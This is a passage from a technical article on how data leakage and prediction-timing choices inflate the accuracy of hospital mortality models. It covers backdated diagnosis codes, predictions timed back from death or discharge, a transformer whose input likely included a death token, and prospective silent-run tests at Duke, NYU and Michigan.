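(The paper gives 0.188, from unrounded values.) Subtracting the second from the first gives the apparent gain of 0.136. A researcher who fixes the timing error, retrains the model and sees the AUROC drop by 0.136 might conclude that the leak's effect was 0.136. A hospital that had installed the old model would have lost 0.323, more than half of which was avoidable with the same data and method.

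The old model would have been of little use. Its AUPRC was 0.654 on backdated test records but 0.071 on records available at the time of prediction. On the available records, random guessing gives about 0.032, and the properly trained model reached 0.222.

The model still has the vital signs, tests and drugs from the first six hours, but a likely reason it does so badly is that it learned the wrong weights for them. The inputs are counts of codes, including codes from earlier stays, so a pneumonia code from last year and one from this week add to the same count.

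In this example with invented weights, a model scores two patients at hour 6. One is on a drug to raise her blood pressure, and the other has a pneumonia code from a stay last year. The model was trained with backdated diagnoses, where a pneumonia code often meant a current pneumonia, so it gives the code a weight of 2.0. It gives the drug only 0.5, because the codes for shock already identified most patients who needed it. The second patient therefore gets the higher score. A model trained on what was available at hour 6 might give the old pneumonia code a weight of 0.4 and the drug 1.8, which would rank the first patient higher.

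When Yang and colleagues tested the reverse mismatch by giving backdated test records to the properly trained model, its AUROC also fell, from 0.829 to 0.721. No hospital would face that situation, but the result shows that late diagnoses in the test data do not raise the AUROC by themselves. The model must also have learned from training data with the same error, as is usual, because researchers prepare both sets with the same program.

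With available records, the AUROC rises from 0.829 at six hours to 0.863 at 48 hours, as more test results and treatments enter the record. With backdated diagnoses, it stays between 0.963 and 0.969 over the same period, because the model has had the final diagnoses since admission and the later records add little.

### How far the experiment can be generalized

The models were logistic regressions. A deep network might depend on the backdated codes more heavily or less, and the experiment can't tell which.

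The data include only stays of at least 72 hours. This excludes patients who died in the first three days, for whom an estimate at hour 6 would matter most. A live system couldn't apply this restriction, or the Google study's 24-hour minimum. The outcome also only approximates death in the hospital. It counts any patient whose recorded date of death is no later than the day after discharge, including a few who went home or to a hospice and died there the next day.

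The two versions of the data are also extremes. Backdating moved every diagnosis to admission, so a study that uses codes only for diabetes and heart failure should have much less inflation. The strict version withholds all diagnosis codes from the current stay, although the doctors knew some of those diagnoses by hour 6. A hospital with a dated list of each patient's problems could fairly give its model that information and might get an AUROC above 0.829. Part of the 0.136 difference therefore comes from information that staff had at the time, but the way it was recorded makes it impossible to separate from the rest.

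The fall from 0.965 to 0.642 comes from one fitted model and one set of patients, and the confidence interval for the difference is 0.295 to 0.352. These limitations could not make the effect small for this kind of model.

### Late results and late notes

Backdated diagnoses are the extreme case of late filing. A milder case is the blood test from the first section, which the nurse drew at hour 40 and the laboratory reported at hour 48. Ignoring that delay also breaks the time rule, but it made little difference in the same experiment. A model trained by event time alone came within 0.012 of the properly trained model's AUROC when Yang and colleagues tested both on available records.

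This result is not very surprising, because at hour 44 a delay matters only for tests already drawn but not yet reported. For the woman in the example, that is one sample in two days of records. A blood value seen a few hours early is also only one more measurement of a sick patient, and it doesn't reveal the outcome as a code for brain death does. However, the result depends on MIMIC's timestamps. For 11% of the timed entries, the source had no availability time and the system used the event time instead, so none of the three versions accounts for any delay in those entries.

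*TWICE* contains a similar check for notes. Its model uses the type of each note but not its text, and places the note at the time of the service it describes. For 10% of notes, that time is before the note was created. To test the effect, *TWICE* moves every note to the time it was first filed and retrains a simpler comparison model. The model's average AUROC over 44 prediction tasks went from 0.844 to 0.843, a change about as large as the variation between two runs. Across all 47 tasks, the AUROC fell on 24 and rose on 21. Because the text of the notes was left out, this check can't measure how much it would leak. A note that reads "family agrees to comfort care" would give away far more than its type if it reached the model half a day early.

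Results from a different task suggest that the content of late records does matter. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a model has to name an emergency patient's diagnoses at the moment of admission, using MIMIC-IV records. The main version of the test selects records by event time, so it includes the report of a scan done before admission even if the radiologist finished the report afterward. Switching to storage time removed 19% of the radiology reports but under 3% of the laboratory results. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.546 to 0.512. The loss was modest, and the model stayed well ahead of the best untrained competitor, which scored 0.385, but the change affected the records of only a quarter of the patients. Radiology reports often name the diagnosis the model has to find.

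## What happens when the prediction is made just before death?

A study can report an AUROC that no hospital could reproduce, even if its model uses only data available at the prediction time. This happens when the researcher chooses that time by looking up how each patient's stay ended. For patients who died, the prediction time is a fixed interval before death, such as 24 hours. For survivors, the researcher counts back from discharge or picks a random moment. Hospital staff couldn't choose prediction times this way, because they don't know in advance when a patient will die.

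### Counting back from the end of the stay

The woman with pneumonia died at hour 130. Suppose that a man of the same age arrived with the same illness and went home at hour 130. A researcher could compare them at either of two moments:

| Prediction time | Woman, dies at hour 130 | Man, goes home at hour 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours after arrival | Fast pulse, low oxygen, on an antibiotic | Fast pulse, low oxygen, on an antibiotic |
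| 24 hours before the end of the stay (hour 106) | In intensive care, with a DNR order signed six hours ago | Normal pulse, no extra oxygen, walking about |

An experienced doctor might not be able to tell at hour 12 which of them will die, but at hour 106 a visitor could. If the researcher counts back from the end, every pair in the test resembles the second row. A hospital that ran the model each morning would also have to rank patients on the earlier days, when it is much less clear who will die.

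If each prediction is made 24 hours before the stay ends, the model only has to distinguish patients who are about to die from those about to be discharged. On a real ward, most patients will neither die nor be discharged within the next day. The design can also reveal the length of stay if the inputs include the hours since admission, since adding 24 gives the total.

A cruder version ends the two groups' records at different points. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes this for sepsis, where the records of patients with sepsis run from admission to its onset and everyone else's run to discharge. A model can then use the time since admission to help tell the groups apart, along with events that typically come shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator. The same mistake is possible with deaths. If the woman's record stops at hour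 106 and the man's runs to hour 130, his includes the prescriptions he takes home, and a model can learn that patients with such prescriptions survive. At hour 44 on a real ward, almost nobody has them yet, so the model lacks one of its best signs of survival.

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call the general problem temporal bias and demonstrate it with a deliberately extreme example, predicting childbirth from insurance claims. They trained some models on one month of claims, taken three months before each birth, and on a matched month for people who did not give birth. Claims from late pregnancy are easy to recognize, so these models did well on test data with the same design. The researchers then used them to predict, from everyone's January claims, who would give birth during 2015. The models' accuracy fell sharply, since a woman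 who delivers in November, for example, is not yet pregnant in January. Models trained on January claims did better, though not as well as the first test had suggested they could.

A recurrent network performed better than logistic regression on the unrealistic test but worse on the realistic one, so using the first test to choose between them would have led to the worse method. The effect on mortality models should be smaller, because dying in the hospital has no starting point as clearly defined as conception.

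Researchers still use this design. *Explainable machine learning model for in-hospital hypoglycemia risk* (2026) predicts dangerously low blood sugar in hospital patients with a form of diabetes. For patients who had an episode, the prediction time is the last normal glucose reading before it. For the others, it is a random normal reading. The paper presents this as a way to reduce leakage. It does keep the episode out of the inputs, but a nurse who takes a normal reading can't know whether it will be the last one before an episode.

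### Two tasks, timed from admission and from the event

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, measured the effect on data from MIMIC-III. Their first task was to predict death in the hospital, using 49,909 adult admissions, of which 5,244 ended in death. The second was to predict a low level of potassium in the blood (below 3.5) within the next 12 hours. A simple linear model received 1,222 values summarizing the 12 hours before each prediction. The researchers compared these ways of timing the predictions:

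- **Death, one prediction per stay:** 12 hours after admission, or 24 hours before death or discharge.
- **Death, repeated predictions:** every 24 hours forward from admission, or every 24 hours backward from the end of the stay to its beginning.
- **Low potassium:** every 12 hours from admission, or 12 hours before each potassium test.

| Task | Training predictions timed from | Test predictions timed from | AUROC |
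|---|---|---|---|
| Death, one prediction | End of stay | End of stay | 0.963 |
| Death, repeated predictions | End of stay | Admission | 0.831 |
| Death, repeated predictions | Admission | Admission | 0.882 |
| Low potassium | Potassium test | Potassium test | 0.897 |
| Low potassium | Potassium test | Admission | 0.740 |
| Low potassium | Admission | Admission | 0.829 |

The model with the AUROC of 0.963 did significantly worse on predictions timed from admission. Subtracting 0.831 from 0.963 doesn't give the size of that drop, because the two figures come from different versions of the task. The potassium results allow the calculation that Yang and colleagues made for backdated diagnoses. The evaluation inflation is 0.897 − 0.740 = 0.157, and the training deficit is 0.829 − 0.740 = 0.089. A researcher who compared only the two studies with matching designs would find a difference of 0.897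 − 0.829 = 0.068.

When potassium was not measured at the time being predicted, Sherman and colleagues used the most recent earlier result as the answer. If that result came from before the prediction, the model may already have had the answer as an input. A model trained on predictions timed from admission could learn to exploit this, while one trained only on real upcoming tests would be less likely to, so the true training deficit may be smaller than 0.089. When the model instead made a prediction each time a doctor ordered a potassium test, so that the answer was always a new result, the AUROC was only 0.738. Sherman and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this task to doctors ordering tests when they suspect a change, and warn against comparing the figure directly with the others.

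The repeated predictions of death help to explain the single prediction's AUROC of 0.963. When the backward count continued to the start of the stay, the model's AUROC was slightly lower than on the test timed from admission, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sherman and colleagues suspect that the single prediction did so well because it used only the easiest cases, those just before the end. That fits the evidence, since both versions counted backward in the same way and only the single prediction was confined to the last day.

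Sherman and colleagues do not explain why training on the backward series gave a worse model, 0.831 against 0.882. Both training sets were made from about half a million examples spread over the same stays.

Timing predictions from admission is not enough. A model trained only on hour 12 but used throughout the stay had an AUROC of 0.821, because patients on their sixth day look different from patients on their first. Long stays also contribute more examples than short ones. When the researchers drew six examples at random from every stay, the AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.900.

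### Backward and forward selection for one-year mortality

Counting back from death can distort a study even when the prediction comes months earlier, because it also determines which patients enter the data. Researchers at a New York City hospital tested this with a model that predicts death or discharge to hospice within a year of admission. They had 98,946 admissions from 2013 to 2016 to develop it.

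For the backward version, the researchers copied the rules Avati and colleagues used for Stanford's palliative care model, choosing one date per patient by counting back from death or the last visit. This left 23,579 admissions, about a quarter of the total. For the forward version, they started from each admission and looked up what happened over the following year. This kept 92,148 admissions. They trained a random forest on each set and tested both models on 17,868 admissions from 2017. These included patients whom backward selection tends to exclude, such as people with little earlier history and people who die within days of arriving.

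| Selection of training data | AUROC in development | AUROC on 2017 admissions | AUPRC on 2017 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward from the outcome | 0.899 | 0.832 | 0.416 |
| Forward from admission | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.565 |

During development, the two models looked equally good. On the later patients, the backward model's score fell by 0.067 and the forward model's by 0.021. Their AUPRC values can also be compared, because both were tested on the same 2017 patients, and the difference in AUPRC is larger.

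The forward model had almost four times as much training data, which probably accounts for part of its lead in 2017. The backward model's development figure was also much further from its later result than the forward model's was, and the amount of data does not explain this. A more likely reason is that the selected patients no longer resembled the patients seen in practice. The backward rules also distributed deaths and survivors differently over time. Deaths occur at a fairly steady rate, but a survivor's last visit tends to be recent, so survivors are concentrated in the later years of the data.

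The hospital would also have had trouble choosing a threshold for the backward model. When the researchers set a threshold to reach a given precision in the test data and applied it to the 2017 data, both precision and recall changed substantially, and the direction depended on the precision they had aimed for. The forward model usually did somewhat better on the 2017 data than on the test data. However, the 2017 evaluation did not quite match conditions on a real ward, because the researchers left out patients whom they could not follow for a year.

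### A small transformer with and without the end of the stay

A model that reads the whole stay also makes its prediction at the end. The comparison of 48-hour records with whole stays by Sainsbury and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how much this can matter. Their transformer has 14.5 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Here are the results for its full internal activity, next to those for the token count and the sparse features:

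| Data | Window | Token count | Full activity | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.864 | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| MIMIC-IV | Full stay | 0.945 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.827 | 0.880 | 0.871 |
| eICU | Full stay | 0.855 | 0.967 | 0.998 |

Sainsbury and colleagues mark the full-stay results as contaminated and report them only for transparency. They name comfort care orders, withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory results of dying patients as likely causes. *FlatASCEND*, the companion paper on the same network (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026), describes tokens for laboratory results, vital signs, drugs, diagnoses and demographic details, plus a few special markers, but no category for orders that limit treatment. Unless one of the 22 diagnosis codes stands for palliative care, the network could detect a comfort care order only indirectly,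 from signs such as a new opioid.

One of the special markers is a token for death. If it was in the full sequences, the network was reading the outcome itself. The formula for a single flag shows how strong a signal the sparse features must have had. For a flag that no survivor has, it reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = s + a(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the share of deaths with the flag and $a$ is the AUROC of everything else. To get from 0.836 to 0.997 on MIMIC-IV, the flag would have to mark 98% of the patients who died. Even if the rest of the full stay were worth 0.945, as the token count suggests, it would have to mark 95%. No end-of-life order in the clinical studies comes close to that. At Stanford, 82% of the patients who died had some limit on resuscitation, and so did some survivors.

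Judging by the methods, the network's input probably included the death token. Sainsbury and colleagues say they removed it from the token count, but they mention no such step for the network, which they ran on "the full token sequence". For the 48-hour test, they cut later tokens from the inputs but kept them to establish the outcome, which implies that the sequences contain the death token.

The death token would also explain why the sparse features do worse than the full activity at 48 hours and better on the full stay, in both databases. The researchers averaged the network's activity over all the tokens of a stay, so a sparse feature that responds only to the death token would average zero for every survivor and more than zero for every patient who died. The full activity is never zero, so one token among hundreds is harder to detect in its average.

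There is also evidence that the death token doesn't explain the whole increase. The token count excludes it, but its score still rose by 0.081 on MIMIC-IV, so the end of the stay reveals a lot about the outcome even without the token. The companion paper also limits MIMIC-IV sequences to 512 tokens, which would remove the death tokens from long stays if the limit cuts off the end. Running the test again without the token would settle the question, but the code is private.

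The 48-hour results may have the same problem on a smaller scale. A patient who dies at hour 30 has a death token within the first 48 hours, and the method description includes no rule excluding such patients.

Excluding the sparse features, using data from the full stay raised the network's AUROC by 0.061 on MIMIC-IV and by 0.087 on eICU. Leakage after hour 48 can explain only part of these increases, because some of the improvement comes from legitimate new measurements, such as those of a patient whose kidneys fail on day four.

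That limit applies only to the reported figure. The model trained on full stays could lose more than 0.061 or 0.087 if a hospital ran it at hour 48, just as the model trained on backdated diagnoses lost more than its apparent gain.

### Accuracy by lead time in four intensive care databases

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing how much timing alone can help a model predict death when its inputs contain hardly any trace of end-of-life decisions. The network reads 48 hours of intensive care data. Its 16 inputs include blood pressure, a coma score, creatinine and the doses of drugs that raise blood pressure, but no notes or resuscitation orders. The researchers also excluded patients with orders limiting life support wherever the database recorded such orders.

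The network was trained and tested on the final 48 hours of each stay, up to death or discharge from the unit. After it was adapted to each database, its AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.986. The paper states that these figures don't support using the network for early warning, and reports that accuracy over the whole stay was substantially lower.

They then moved the 48-hour window back from the end of the stay without retraining the network. The woman with pneumonia was in intensive care from hour 30 to hour 130. If her DNR order had not excluded her, the network would have used data from hours 82 to 130 at a lead time of zero and from hours 34 to 82 at a lead time of 48 hours. Her stay was too short for the 72-hour test.

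| Hours from prediction to end of stay | MIMIC-IV (Boston) | Amsterdam | eICU (US hospitals) | HiRID (Bern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| 6 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| 12 | 0.907 | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.852 |
| 24 | 0.883 | 0.906 | 0.868 | 0.824 |
| 48 | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.767 |
| 72 | 0.789 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.729 |

In Bern, moving the prediction six hours earlier raised the share of misordered pairs from about 1 in 100 to 9 in 100. The database with the best result at the end of the stay had the worst result at every lead time of six hours or more.

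Two features of the test bias these numbers in opposite directions. The researchers trained the network only on final windows, so one trained on earlier data might do better at 24 or 48 hours. But they still counted every lead time back from the end of the stay, which for survivors is discharge. A survivor 24 hours before leaving the unit is usually well on the way to recovery, so even the 24-hour figure is better than a hospital would see if it ran the network every morning. The patients also differ from row to row, because a longer lead time requires a longer stay. In Boston, the test set shrank from 6,232 stays at zero hours to 2,183 at 72.

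Patients shared between the training and test data don't seem to explain the high figures. In Boston, 31.5% of the test stays belonged to patients who also had a stay in the training data, but removing those test stays only changed the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.968.

Pardo and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves toward the end mostly because survivors' scores fall as they recover, rather than because dying patients look worse and worse. The average score of the patients who died was already high in the earliest windows and stayed roughly flat for a week or two.

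A calculation with invented numbers shows how large that effect can be. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that patients who die score 1.5 points higher on average. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.86$$

If the survivors' average then falls by one point while the average for the patients who die stays the same, the difference is 2.5 points and the AUROC becomes 0.96, even though the network has learned nothing new about the patients who die.

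The network therefore works more like a measure of how ill patients are than a forecast of when they will die. Pardo and colleagues combine it with a second network, which predicts discharge, to sort patients every hour into four groups, one of which is "dead within 48 hours". For each patient who died, they looked for the time when the display switched to that group and stayed there. It never did for 54% to 85% of these patients, depending on the database. For the rest, the median warning was one to four hours.

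Part of this failure comes from the cutoffs used to form the groups, because the network's probabilities are badly calibrated and the researchers had not corrected them. With a cutoff chosen on the test data, the same network flags 89% to 95% of the deaths in the final window. It is unknown whether better cutoffs would also give earlier warnings. For now, Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the score to staff as a running indicator of severity, not as a sign that death is near.

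## Do the models keep their accuracy on live patients?

Nearly all the AUROCs so far come from finished stays, and the researcher has to cut those records back to what staff could read at the time. In a prospective test, the hospital runs the model on current patients and stores the scores, and the researchers wait to see who dies. If the scores are hidden from staff to keep them from influencing treatment, researchers call the test a silent run.

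A prospective test is the strongest check against late records because the model makes its predictions before those records exist, so the test doesn't rely on timestamps.

A model tested on live patients can still score well by predicting deaths that staff already expect. A correct prediction made just after a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, for example, counts toward the live AUROC like any other. High live accuracy shows that the model works with the records available at the time, but staff may learn nothing new from its predictions.

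### Why a fall in accuracy is ambiguous

If a model's AUROC falls when a hospital starts running it, leakage in the retrospective data is one possible cause. Another is that live patients are more recent, and treatments, hospital units and coding rules may have changed. The hospital may also use the model for a narrower group than the one in the original test. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models for improving palliative and end-of-life care outcomes* reports that counting only the patients eligible for the decision support system lowered the AUROCs of several mortality models from 0.84–0.89 to 0.79–0.86, even on past data.

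Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found a way to separate some of these causes. Their model, at the University of Michigan, predicts infection with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, not death, but the method would work for either. On 26,864 live stays from July 2020 to June 2021, the AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on records from the year before. The researchers then extracted the live patients' records again from the research database, as they would for a retrospective study, and the AUROC was 0.783. The fall of 0.011 therefore has two parts:

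$$\underbrace{(0.778 - 0.783)}_{\text{change over time}} + \underbrace{(0.783 - 0.767)}_{\text{live versus research data}} = -0.005 + 0.016$$

The newer patients were, if anything, slightly easier to rank, and the fall came from the difference between live and research data. (The total is small enough to be chance, with a confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.056.)

Even the 0.016 difference doesn't measure leakage alone. Some of it came from late information. The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could arrive up to a day after the result, and staff revised the start and end dates of drugs as treatment plans changed. Other differences came from faults. The live system processed ward locations differently from the research database, and it failed to run on 10 of 356 days. The live and retrospective scores were far apart in 46 stays, 41 of which included many days when the system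 had failed.

### The Duke model

The clearest live result for death in the hospital comes from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital Mortality* (2020), Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues used 75,247 hospitalizations at three hospitals to develop and test a model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die in the hospital. The model combines many decision trees and uses demographic details plus the vital signs, laboratory results and drugs recorded between arrival and the order to admit. For two months in 2019, it ran on live patients at the main hospital without showing clinicians its predictions.

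| Test | Hospitalizations | Death rate | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital, 2014–15 | about 10,800 | 3.0% | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Main hospital, 2018 | 16,122 | 2.7% | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Second hospital, 2018 | 6,586 | 1.8% | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Third hospital, 2018 | 4,086 | 2.1% | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Main hospital, live, 2019 | 5,273 | 1.6% | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The live AUROC lies between the two retrospective values for the same hospital. But the live test included only 84 deaths, and its confidence interval of 0.83 to 0.90 is consistent with a fall of 0.04 from the original 0.87.

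The AUPRC fell by half, from 0.29 on data from 2014–15 to 0.14 on live patients. Most of the fall came before the model went live, since the AUPRC was already down to 0.17 on retrospective data from 2018. Deaths were also rarer in the live period, which lowers the AUPRC of random guessing. The live AUPRC was about 9 times that level, compared with 10 times in 2014–15 and 6 times in 2018.

These results suggest that leakage inflated the retrospective AUROC very little, as one would expect, since the model's inputs did not include diagnosis codes, notes or resuscitation orders. Brajer and colleagues mention an earlier model that used resuscitation status and had a retrospective AUROC of 0.883, but it had not been tested on live patients.

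The Duke test was also a little less strict than a true real-time run. The hospital's reporting database updated overnight, so the model ran at 5 a.m. and scored patients between 5 and 29 hours after admission. It used only data from before the admission order, but those data could have included results that the laboratory filed a few hours late. Some patients could also have died before the model ran, and the paper doesn't explain how such deaths were counted.

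A later Duke model had more opportunity to learn from clinicians' decisions. Its inputs included past diagnoses, orders such as heart monitoring, and the collection of a blood sample, which was recorded separately from the result because the result may not be ready at admission. *Mortality Model Information/Evaluation*, a page from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, reports that the model's AUROC for death within 30 days fell from 0.88 on records from 2019 to 0.86 in a silent run from April to August 2020, while its AUPRC fell from 0.34 to 0.31. The page gives no confidence intervals, and the run took place in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, so such small falls could have many causes.

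### The New York 60-day model

*Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model* (Major and Aphinyanaphongs, 2020) describes a model at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, that predicts death or a move to hospice within 60 days of admission. The researchers developed it on 128,941 admissions. Its 9,614 inputs are demographic details and records from the previous year, up to the day before admission, so orders and codes from the current stay can't leak into it. On admissions from 2017, its AUROC was 0.872 and its AUPRC was 0.280.

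We can't compare these figures with a live AUROC, because the researchers collected outcomes only for the patients the model flagged. From October 2018 to June 2019, the model scored 41,728 admissions, typically within two minutes of admission, and flagged 104. The researchers had chosen a threshold at which they expected 75% of flagged patients to die or enter hospice within 60 days. After they set aside 27 flags as badly timed, 50 of the other 77 patients (65%) did so. Chance could almost explain the shortfall, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 75%. Another 17 patients died or entered hospice after the 60 days, and they account for most of the false alarms.

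Of the 27 flags the researchers excluded, 11 were for patients who had come to the hospital for hospice care. The model identified these patients from records available at the time of prediction, but their doctors already expected them to die. Running a model live does not exclude such patients, so the researchers had to remove them by hand.

An earlier 12-week silent run partly answers Pinker's question about how many high-risk patients the clinicians would have missed. A hospital doctor reviewed 95 patients and expected 74 to benefit from supportive care. Many were not yet receiving it, though the paper doesn't give the number.

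### The COVID-19 model

NYU Langone's model for COVID-19 patients lost more accuracy. In *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Razavian, Major and colleagues (2020) wanted to find patients who could safely go home. They defined a favorable outcome as 96 hours without death, discharge to hospice, intensive care, oxygen support beyond low flow through a nasal tube, or readmission. The final model was a logistic regression.

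| Test | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, all predictions | 0.951 | 0.886 |
| Retrospective, without patients on high oxygen support | 0.781 | 0.895 |
| Live, all predictions | 0.868 | 0.908 |

The middle row may explain why the AUROC fell while the AUPRC rose slightly. High oxygen support was both an input to the model and one of the unfavorable outcomes. A patient already on a ventilator will almost certainly have an unfavorable outcome over the next 96 hours, so the model ranks such patients at the bottom and is nearly always right. They raise the AUROC by adding many pairs of patients with opposite outcomes that the model easily ranks in the right order. They hardly affect the AUPRC, which here depends mainly on whether the patients ranked at the top have favorable outcomes.

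The live test may simply have had fewer of these easy cases. The earlier formula for a flag that appears in only one group can show how large the effect would be. Let $s$ be the share of unfavorable predictions made while the patient was on high oxygen support. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = s + 0.781\,(1-s)$$

A fall in the share $s$ from 78% to 40% would explain the whole drop in AUROC from 0.951 to 0.868, even if the model ranked all the other patients as well as before.

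The paper doesn't report this share, but other figures fit the explanation. Among the retrospective patients, 46% needed more oxygen support than a nasal tube provides, compared with 35% of the live patients. The precision and recall at the model's thresholds imply that about 34% of retrospective predictions and 56% of live ones had a favorable outcome. Random guessing would therefore have an AUPRC of about 0.34 in the retrospective test and 0.56 in the live one, so the model's rise from 0.886 to 0.908 doesn't mean that it improved.

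The live system also made predictions more often than the retrospective test, every half hour instead of once per blood count (about once a day). It made 109,913 predictions for 445 patients. The reported confidence interval for the live AUROC, 0.868 to 0.869, is far too narrow because it appears to have been calculated as if the predictions were independent.

Several other causes could have contributed. Treatment of COVID-19 changed quickly between March and late May 2020. Staff could see the live scores and act on them. The live system also gave no score when a value was missing, whereas the researchers had filled in missing values for the retrospective test. Leakage may also have contributed, but the paper doesn't report a second extraction of the live patients' records, like the one in Michigan, that could separate the effect of leakage from the other causes.

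Doctors already know that a patient on a ventilator can't go home, so the AUROC for the remaining patients is more informative. It was only 0.781 before the model went live.

### Sepsis predictions before clinicians act

The tests of Epic's sepsis model mentioned earlier show how much an AUROC can depend on predictions made after clinicians have acted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports the AUROC of 0.47 for version 1, based on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan. Counting every score up to discharge gave the same model an AUROC of 0.87. Other hospitals' results for this version were as high as 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey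 and colleagues, 2026) reports the much smaller drop for version 2, from a live test with 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The result was less reassuring in a silent run at Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, described in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, perhaps because sepsis was more common among the patients who still had a score to count. None of the live mortality tests reports a comparable AUROC for predictions made before the first order limiting treatment.

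### Recent live tests

One of the few recent live tests of a mortality model comes from the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran a model that predicts death in the hospital after surgery. Its AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.925 for the original version on past records. The original was meant to make its prediction before the operation, but it used the code for the surgical procedure, which is not available until afterward. The researchers had to remove this leak before running the model live.

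The fall of 0.055 still doesn't measure the effect of that leak. The researchers cut the inputs from 58 to 32, mostly because each one needed its own connection to the live data. They also left out outpatients, who were probably easy to rank because few of them die in the hospital, and they counted only one operation per patient.

All the models in these live tests are logistic regressions or combinations of decision trees. Published live tests of deep-learning models that predict death are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. In 2020, Brajer and colleagues knew of no live test of Google's model, which had reached AUROCs of up to 0.95 on retrospective data. Silent runs are feasible for other predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a six-month silent run of a model that predicts length of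 stay, covering 1,052 admissions at a London children's hospital.

Researchers still commonly test deep-learning mortality models on existing databases. *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* (2026) uses three of them, and its model relies on demographic details, the intervals between intensive care admissions and the ICD codes for each admission. If those include codes for the current stay, a live system would not have them until the patient had died or gone home.

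## How can leakage be found in a finished model?

A live test takes months and needs a hospital willing to run the model. Researchers can also test for leakage in several ways using records they already have. Each of these tests misses some leaks, so passing one is weak evidence that the model has no leakage.

### The AUROC of each feature alone

The quickest test ranks the patients by one feature at a time and calculates an AUROC for each. A field that separates patients who died from those who survived almost perfectly, such as a discharge status of "expired", stands out. The test should also treat whether a value is missing as a feature, because an end to blood tests can be a sign of comfort care.

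End-of-life orders don't stand out in this way. If a yes-or-no entry marks a share $s$ of the patients who die and a share $f$ of the survivors, its AUROC alone is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{s-f}{2}$$

At Stanford, comfort care orders marked 50% of deaths and 0.6% of survivors, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The Charlson index, which mostly counts chronic conditions, had the same AUROC in the Ghent study. Rare entries are even harder to notice by AUROC. If a brain death code marks 2% of deaths and no survivors, its AUROC is only 0.51, although every patient with the code dies. For yes-or-no entries, the share of marked patients who die is a better warning sign than AUROC. For comfort care orders at Stanford, that share was 93%.

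*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a software package that includes a scan of this kind, which flags any feature with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Korkmaz tested the scan by planting four kinds of leak in artificial data that otherwise contained nothing predictive. It found a slightly noisy copy of the outcome in all 50 runs but never flagged the other three leaks, one of which carried no information in this setup. A joint scan, which tests whether the features together predict the outcome, was positive in 74% of the runs with a leak and 6% of those without. But when Korkmaz added a real signal to the data, the joint scan was positive every time, with or without a leak. Hospital records always contain a real signal, so the joint scan is of little use for mortality models.

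The single-feature scan can also miss a copy of the outcome if the copy is noisy enough. Korkmaz added three leaking features to a model that predicts three-year survival in ovarian cancer, and the model's AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.810. The strongest of the three, the outcome with heavy random noise added, had an AUROC of only 0.77 on its own.

### Feature importance and attribution

Importance scores estimate how much a trained model relies on each input overall, and attribution estimates this for a single prediction. Both can expose an obvious leak. Critics of the high blood pressure model could see from its published list of important inputs alone that five of the top six were drugs for high blood pressure.

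Finding nothing suspicious on a list of a model's most important features is much weaker evidence than finding something, especially for a deep model. If a comfort care decision is reflected in a hundred different tokens, each token can rank below creatinine even though together they affect the prediction more. In Stanford's palliative care model, for example, deleting the most influential code barely changed one patient's predicted risk.

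Inspecting a network's internal features doesn't reliably reveal leakage. Sainsbury and colleagues split a MIMIC-IV network into sparse features, and the one that best predicted death by itself responded mainly to high troponin, a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement. A doctor would find that plausible. Yet the sparse features reached an AUROC of 0.997 on full stays, a result the researchers mark as contaminated.

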